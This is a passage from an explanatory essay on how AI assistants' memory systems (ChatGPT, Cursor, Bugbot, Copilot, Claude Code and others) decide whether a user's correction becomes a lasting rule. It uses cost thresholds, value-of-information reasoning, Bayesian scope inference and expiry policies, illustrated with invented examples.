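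The table compares these two with the earlier cases. Its entries for ChatGPT's saved memories, Cursor and Windsurf rely partly on extracted prompts, as does the "How to apply" line for Claude Code.

| System | Who decides to store | What counts as evidence | Scope recorded | Is the user asked? | How a rule ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | The model in the chat | An explicit request, or information likely to stay true | Whatever the note's wording includes | Only if it is unclear whether to save | The user deletes it |
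| ChatGPT background synthesis | A background process | Past chats | The summary's wording, plus an optional project limit | No | The process rewrites it, or the user edits it |
| Cursor Memories (2025) | One model suggests, another grades | General, actionable wording | Project | Yes, for background memories in later versions | The user deletes it |
| Windsurf's Cascade (2025) | The coding agent | Anything that seems important | Workspace | No, but the user can reject it | The agent or user deletes it |
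| Claude Code auto memory | The coding agent | Corrections and confirmed approaches | Project, sometimes with a "How to apply" line | Not normally | Claude or the user deletes it |
| TellOnce | A background model | The user's words about duration and scope | Scope, conditions and exceptions | No | The user retracts or replaces it |
| Bugbot learned rules | An automatic process, or a user's command | Reactions, replies and human reviews | Repository, with optional file paths | No | Bugbot disables it, or the user deletes it |
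| Copilot Memory | The coding agent | Stated or implied preferences, and code | User or repository | Sometimes, through a permission prompt | 28 days without use, or the user deletes it |

Most of these systems base a memory's scope on where the user was working and leave any finer condition to the wording of the note. Copilot's permission prompt is better than most because it names the scope before anything is stored. Since May 2026, it has stated whether an entry will apply to the user across repositories or be visible to everyone who contributes to a single repository, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). A programmer who sees that "skip the tests" is about to apply everywhere can refuse, but neither option fits a personal preference about one prototype.

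### Signals in the correction and after it

Wording about duration is the easiest signal to use, and the model in TellOnce's tests handled it well. But such wording can mislead. "From now on, call them clients" may apply only to the rest of a report, and "never touch that table" may hold only until a database migration finishes. The lack of such a phrase is weak evidence either way.

An assistant can also keep a temporary instruction and label it as temporary. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write each belief about a user with its evidence, scope and status. In one of their examples, an order for oat milk applies to a single delivery. The record keeps the exact quantity but does not affect later orders.

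When a user explicitly says "remember this", only the scope is in doubt, so it is more useful to ask "For condolence notes, or for everything?" than "Shall I save that?" VS Code, a code editor in which many people use Copilot, advises users to state the scope when it matters, as in "Across all my repositories, remember that..."

This advice is important because Bugbot has a shortcut for adding rules. According to Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation, a developer can write "@cursor remember" followed by a fact in a comment on any pull request, and Bugbot will apply that fact to future reviews. A learned rule covers the whole repository unless its optional file-path field is filled in. One remark about one pull request can therefore become a repository-wide rule without the repeated evidence that other learned rules need.

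If a user gives a reason for a correction, such as an outage, the assistant can limit the rule to that situation, but people's reasons are often incomplete. A programmer who says "no time for tests" may be describing an emergency or their usual workload.

An assistant can also consider what the correction is about. "This letter is too cheerful" criticises a draft, while "you keep adding summaries" criticises one of the assistant's habits, which will probably come up again. The work may also be for someone else. HabitusMem's developers point out that a gift chosen for a friend reveals little about the user's own taste, and the same could be true of a condolence note written to suit a grieving family. The grammar of a correction doesn't reliably show what it is about, though. "There are debug files in this folder" describes a folder, but the user may be complaining about the assistant's habit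 of leaving such files behind.

Repeated corrections are good evidence of a lasting preference only if they have different causes. A string of requests during one outage, for example, shares a single cause. A lack of repetition is harder to interpret, since a user who stops complaining may be satisfied or may have started fixing the assistant's drafts by hand.

Later contradictions are also ambiguous. "Now add the tests" could mean that the preference has changed, that this task is an exception, or that the stored rule was wrong from the start. Li and colleagues describe an assistant that wrongly treated a correction to its overgeneralised rule about handling one task at a time as only an exception for closely related items. On preferences that changed during the study, assistants with this kind of memory chose correctly both before and after the change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2%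 without memory.

TellOnce requires an explicit retraction before a preference is dropped. This prevents an assistant from dropping a real preference because it misread a request like "now add the tests", but it also keeps mistaken rules in place, because users are unlikely to retract a rule they don't know exists.

### When storing is worth the risk

None of these signals is conclusive, so an assistant has to act on a probability. Suppose it must either store a correction as a general rule or discard it. Let *p* be the probability that the feedback is lasting, *B* the burden on the user of repeating it, and *H* the total harm a wrong rule does before someone notices it.

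If the assistant discards the correction, the expected cost is *pB*, because a user who meant it to last will have to repeat it. If it stores the correction, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*H*. Storing is better when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the assistant should store anything that is more likely than not to be lasting. *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* argues that wrong notes do more harm than missing ones, which means *H* is larger than *B* and the threshold is above 50%, by an amount that depends on the correction.

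In this invented example, *B* and *H* are measured in minutes of the user's time. If the user dislikes exclamation marks everywhere, storing the rule might save them from repeating the correction six times, at 20 seconds each, so *B* is 2. If they meant only the condolence note, the rule might spoil three invitations that take a minute each to fix, so *H* is 3. The assistant should store the rule if *p*, the probability that the user meant it generally, is above 3/5, or 60%.

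The programmer might spend 5 minutes in all repeating "skip the tests." A wrong rule could leave the payment feature without tests. If that carries a one-in-four chance of a bug that takes eight hours to deal with, *H* is 120 minutes and the threshold is 120/125, or 96%. A bare "skip the tests, just patch it" falls far short of that. Halving the harm would lower the threshold only to 92%, so the result doesn't depend on the exact figures.

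The threshold can also be low. If an agent has just run a command on a live database and the user tells it never to do so again, *B* includes the damage from a second accident. With *B* at 120 and *H* at 2, the threshold is below 2%, so the assistant should store the correction immediately.

*H* also depends on how visible the mistake is. The user reads the flat invitation before sending it, but may not notice missing tests until something breaks. An assistant should therefore require more evidence for rules whose effects are hard to see, even when each effect looks minor.

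The assistant can also change *H* by writing a narrower rule. "Skip the tests during outages" can't affect an ordinary payment feature, so it needs much less evidence than "skip the tests". The assistant can do the same calculation for each candidate scope, using that scope's *p*, *B* and *H*.

### When a question is best

The idea of weighing the benefit of a question against the burden of asking it is older than language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it to Horvitz's principles for systems that share control with a user, one of which recommends using dialogue to "resolve key uncertainties".

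Suppose a question costs *c* and always gets a correct answer. Asking is then best when *c* is less than both *pB* and (1 − *p*)*H*, or

*c*/*B* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*H*.

With a question that costs half a minute, the invented numbers give these ranges:

| | Exclamation marks | Skipped tests |
|---|---|---|
| Discard if *p* is below | 25% | 10% |
| Ask if *p* is between | 25% and 83% | 10% and 99.6% |
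| Store if *p* is above | 83% | 99.6% |

If each correction has a 20% chance of being lasting, the assistant should discard the one about exclamation marks without asking, but ask about the tests. A question is never worth asking if it takes longer than *BH*/(*B* + *H*), which is 1.2 minutes for exclamation marks and 4.8 minutes for tests.

The time a question takes also depends on when the assistant asks it. During an outage, an interruption might take 3 minutes of the programmer's time, and asking would be best only if *p* were between 60% and 97.5%. If *p* is 20%, the assistant should patch the code without asking. Once the fix is out and a question takes half a minute again, asking becomes worthwhile.

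This assumes that the user reads the question. If one programmer in twenty would approve a wrong rule just to dismiss the notice, asking at *p* = 20% takes the half minute and adds an expected 4.8 minutes of harm, while discarding the correction would lose only 1 minute. A badly timed request for approval, like the notifications in Cursor, can therefore be worse than not asking. A question that states the scope is safer than a button marked "accept".

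In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes a similar calculation about its current task. It keeps several weighted guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's answer under different guesses, and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is better than that of acting immediately.

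In a test of household tasks, this assistant reached preference satisfaction rates of 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions when they spent more effort on reasoning, so more reasoning alone does not make an assistant ask when it should. The users in the test were simulated, and the questions concerned the current task, while the benefit of asking whether to store a preference may come months later and is harder to estimate.

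Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that when users could easily correct a finished answer, asking a question first often had no advantage over acting and waiting for the correction. Acting first makes sense for a birthday invitation, which the user will read anyway, but not when the assistant might leave out tests, because the user may not correct the omission until a bug appears.

Questions interrupt the user, and Li and colleagues list repeated questions and unnecessary confirmations among the burdens that can make a capable assistant tiresome. But discouraging questions can also leave more of the work undone. *LHAW* (2026) varied how the system prompt described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. When the user was a very busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a failure, the model gained more from each question but completed 56% of the checkpoints in its tasks,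 compared with 64.9% when the user was a supervisor. An assistant can reduce the disruption by continuing to work while it waits for an answer, a possibility that *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes in its analysis. A question about whether to store a rule almost never needs to hold up the current task.

### What a second correction adds

If an assistant discards the first correction or leaves it undecided, a second one gives it more evidence. What the assistant learns depends on where the second correction happens.

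Suppose the user has a lasting preference about exclamation marks that could apply only to condolence notes, to all sad or serious messages, or to all messages. Each scope includes the one before it. Assume the scopes cover 1, 4 and 20 kinds of message, and that all three are equally likely at first.

In Bayesian models of how people generalise from a few examples, a narrow hypothesis gains more than a broad one from an example that fits both. If the examples are random draws from the true scope *h*, which covers |*h*| kinds of message, the probability of *n* particular examples is

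*P*(examples | *h*) = 1/|*h*|ⁿ,

or zero if any example falls outside *h*. This preference for smaller hypotheses is called the *size principle*. Multiplying each value by the scope's initial probability and rescaling so that they add up to 100% gives the following:

| Corrections so far | Condolence notes | Sad or serious messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, on a condolence note | 77% | 19% | 4% |
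| Two, both on condolence notes | 94% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Two, on a condolence note and a message to an ill colleague | 0% | 96% | 4% |

A second complaint about a condolence note makes the narrow rule more likely, because two complaints about the same kind of message would be quite a coincidence if the preference covered all 20 kinds. If the second complaint is instead about the message to the colleague, it rules out the narrowest scope and supports the next broadest. An assistant that only counted complaints would treat these two cases the same. Neither case gives the assistant much reason to change a birthday invitation, but a third complaint, about an invitation, would rule out every scope except "all messages".

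The assistant estimates how likely the preference is to apply to a new message by adding up the probabilities of the scopes that include that message. After the first correction, the preference has a 23% chance of applying to the message to the colleague and a 4% chance of applying to the invitation.

Appelgren and Lascarides' agent, which learned from corrections about coloured shapes, gave its candidate rules equal probability after one ambiguous correction. The size principle would favour the narrowest of them. On its own, though, it would also favour an arbitrary rule such as "condolence notes written on Tuesdays", which fits the evidence and covers even fewer cases. The assistant therefore also needs initial probabilities that make such a rule very unlikely.

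Users correct an assistant only on the tasks they bring to it, and only when it does something they dislike, so real corrections aren't random draws. Someone organising a funeral may write five condolence notes in a week and nothing else, in which case the assistant can learn very little about invitations from five complaints. If the assistant drops the assumption of random draws, repeated complaints about condolence notes no longer favour the narrow rule, but the complaint about the colleague's message still rules it out. Evidence from a different context is therefore more dependable than more complaints from the same one.

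The same approach works for the programmer's possible rules, even though they overlap without being nested. If the programmer next says "skip the tests" during an outage in another project, that supports a rule about urgent fixes. If they say it while working on an ordinary feature in the same project, that supports a rule about that project.

### Keeping a preference close to its source

An assistant can also store each preference with the situation it came from and reuse it only in similar situations, which avoids having to choose an exact scope. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* with an agent that learns from people's edits to its drafts.

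The CIPHER method represents each document as a list of numbers, so that similar documents have similar lists. When a new document arrives, the agent finds the most similar earlier ones, combines the preferences it inferred from them, and writes a draft. If the user changes the draft substantially, a language model infers a preference that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores it with that document. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preference it just used.

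The researchers tested this on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user wanted different styles for different kinds of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and questions and answers for film reviews. The agent was never told which kind of document it had. The table shows the total number of tokens the user added, removed or replaced over 200 documents.

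| What the agent used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learned preferences | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, learned from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One general preference, updated after every document | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Preferences from the five most similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, a general preference was worse than learning nothing, which is direct evidence that overgeneralising feedback can make more work for users than forgetting it. For emails, a general preference helped, but much less than preferences tied to similar documents. Gao and colleagues suggest that a general preference commits the model to one style, so users have to edit more whenever that style is wrong.

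Every edit in this experiment reflected a preference that would hold for the same kind of document. CIPHER has no step for recognising a one-off edit, so it would store one and use it again for similar documents. Restricting reuse to similar documents would limit the damage, and combining several preferences might dilute the mistake. But similar documents can differ in the condition that prompted the edit. An urgent login fix and a routine one involve nearly the same code, and the outage that made the first one urgent may not appear in that code.

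### Waiting for more evidence

Bugbot's learned rules are the clearest commercial example of waiting for more evidence before applying a correction widely. Bugbot learns from reactions to its comments, replies explaining what was wrong, and human reviewers who point out problems it missed. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* describes how it turns these signals into candidate rules and keeps evaluating them against new pull requests. A candidate influences reviews only after enough evidence accumulates, and Bugbot can disable an active rule that consistently gets negative responses.

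Suppose Bugbot comments that an urgent login fix has no tests, and a developer replies, "not now, production is down". That reply might create a candidate rule against asking for tests. If developers accept similar comments on the next few pull requests, the candidate should never become active, so no model has to work out what the developer meant from a single reply.

Cursor does not publish how much evidence a candidate rule needs, or whether the evidence has to come from different people or kinds of work. The size principle suggests that this variety matters as much as the number of responses. During a long outage, a dozen developers might dismiss requests for tests for the same temporary reason. Bugbot can also build rules from a repository's history, and one bad month could make up a large share of that history.

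Some bad rules may be harder to disable than others. Cursor shows teams how many reported problems involve each rule and what percentage the team accepted. A rule that adds comments will collect responses, but one that stops Bugbot from asking for tests produces no comment for anyone to reject. Bugbot would have to learn of that mistake from a human reviewer who noticed the missing tests.

When Zhao announced the feature's wider release, more than 110,000 repositories had enabled learning and Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules. That is fewer than one rule for every two repositories, which may reflect caution or just that many had enabled learning recently. Zhao reports that developers now resolve nearly 80% of the problems Bugbot identifies, up from 52% in July 2025. He attributes the improvement so far to offline experiments, so it is not evidence that learned rules work.

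Some users want a person to make the final decision. In the Cursor forum thread *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a user objected that learned rules exist only in Cursor's dashboard and can conflict with the rules a team keeps under version control. The user proposed that an agent compare each learned rule with the existing ones and that a person then approve it through a pull request. The reviewer would at least see the rule separately from the incident that produced it.

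Waiting makes users repeat themselves, but one extra repetition is often only a small inconvenience. In the invented example, a second complaint about exclamation marks takes 20 seconds. Waiting is a bad policy when repeating the mistake would do serious damage, as with the live database, or when the user has already stated the scope. Zhou and colleagues cover the second case in TellOnce, where an explicit instruction for a project can become a rule without repeated complaints.

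### Letting rules expire

Copilot Memory stores entries without waiting for repeated evidence, but it checks them before use and deletes those that are no longer used. GitHub (2026) first designed these checks for facts about code. In one example, Copilot notices that a version number has to match in three files and stores that fact with a reason and the three locations. A later agent checks those locations before relying on the fact. If the code contradicts it, the agent is supposed to store a corrected version. In GitHub's tests with deliberately false memories, agents consistently found the contradictions.

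Preferences, like Claude Code's notes, are harder to check against code. Copilot could store only repository information until May 2026, when GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) announced that it would also store personal preferences, stated or inferred. Copilot can keep direct quotations from the user as evidence for these preferences, and it uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. That judgement would be fairly easy with a full quotation such as "skip the tests, just patch it, production is down", but not with "skip the tests" alone.

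The storage calculation suggests that the 28-day limit does little by itself to guard against overgeneralised corrections. If a time limit cuts the benefit of a correct rule and the harm of a wrong one by the same fraction, that fraction cancels out and the threshold for storing a rule stays the same. The limit still has some value because it lowers the stakes of each decision. But it improves the choice of rules only if correct rules are renewed more often than wrong ones.

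Copilot's expiry timer may restart whenever it successfully validates and uses an entry. This works well for facts, because outdated facts should fail the check. For preferences, it may preserve overly broad rules and delete narrower ones. "User prefers not to write tests" seems relevant to almost every coding task, so Copilot could keep using and renewing it. "Skip the tests during outages" would expire if the next outage were two months away. Deleting unused rules mostly just shortens the list, since a rule does no harm while unused.

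Expiry therefore erases preferences that are real but rarely needed. Someone who writes one condolence note a year would have to explain the preferred tone every time. A better limit would count relevant occasions instead of days, and renew a rule only when the user had seen its effect and accepted it. A rule about condolence notes could then survive a year in which the user wrote none. A rule to leave out tests would be renewed only if the user noticed that they were missing and approved.

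If users ask Copilot to forget a rule stored in the cloud, it marks the entry down but doesn't permanently delete it, according to VS Code. To delete it, they have to use GitHub's settings.

### Deciding when the next task arrives

All of these methods become easier if the assistant doesn't have to decide how broadly a correction applies as soon as the user makes it. It could save the user's exact words, the date and the task in an inactive record, and interpret the correction when a similar task comes up.

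HabitusMem works somewhat like this. It keeps the raw history of interactions, and whenever the history or the request changes, its model writes a new set of beliefs relevant to the request. It outperformed the other memory systems its developers tested on two benchmarks of changing preferences. But the model has to reread the history each time, and a long history won't fit. On one benchmark the system kept only the beginning, and on the other it kept the beginning and the most recent interactions, so it could miss a correction from the middle.

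An inactive record also lets the assistant ask fewer questions, because it can wait until the answer matters. When the programmer requests the payment feature, the assistant can see that the earlier remark came from an outage and write the tests without asking. If production goes down again, it can patch the code and ask, "Leave out the tests, as with the login fix?" The programmer can reply in a word, which gives the assistant evidence from a second occasion.
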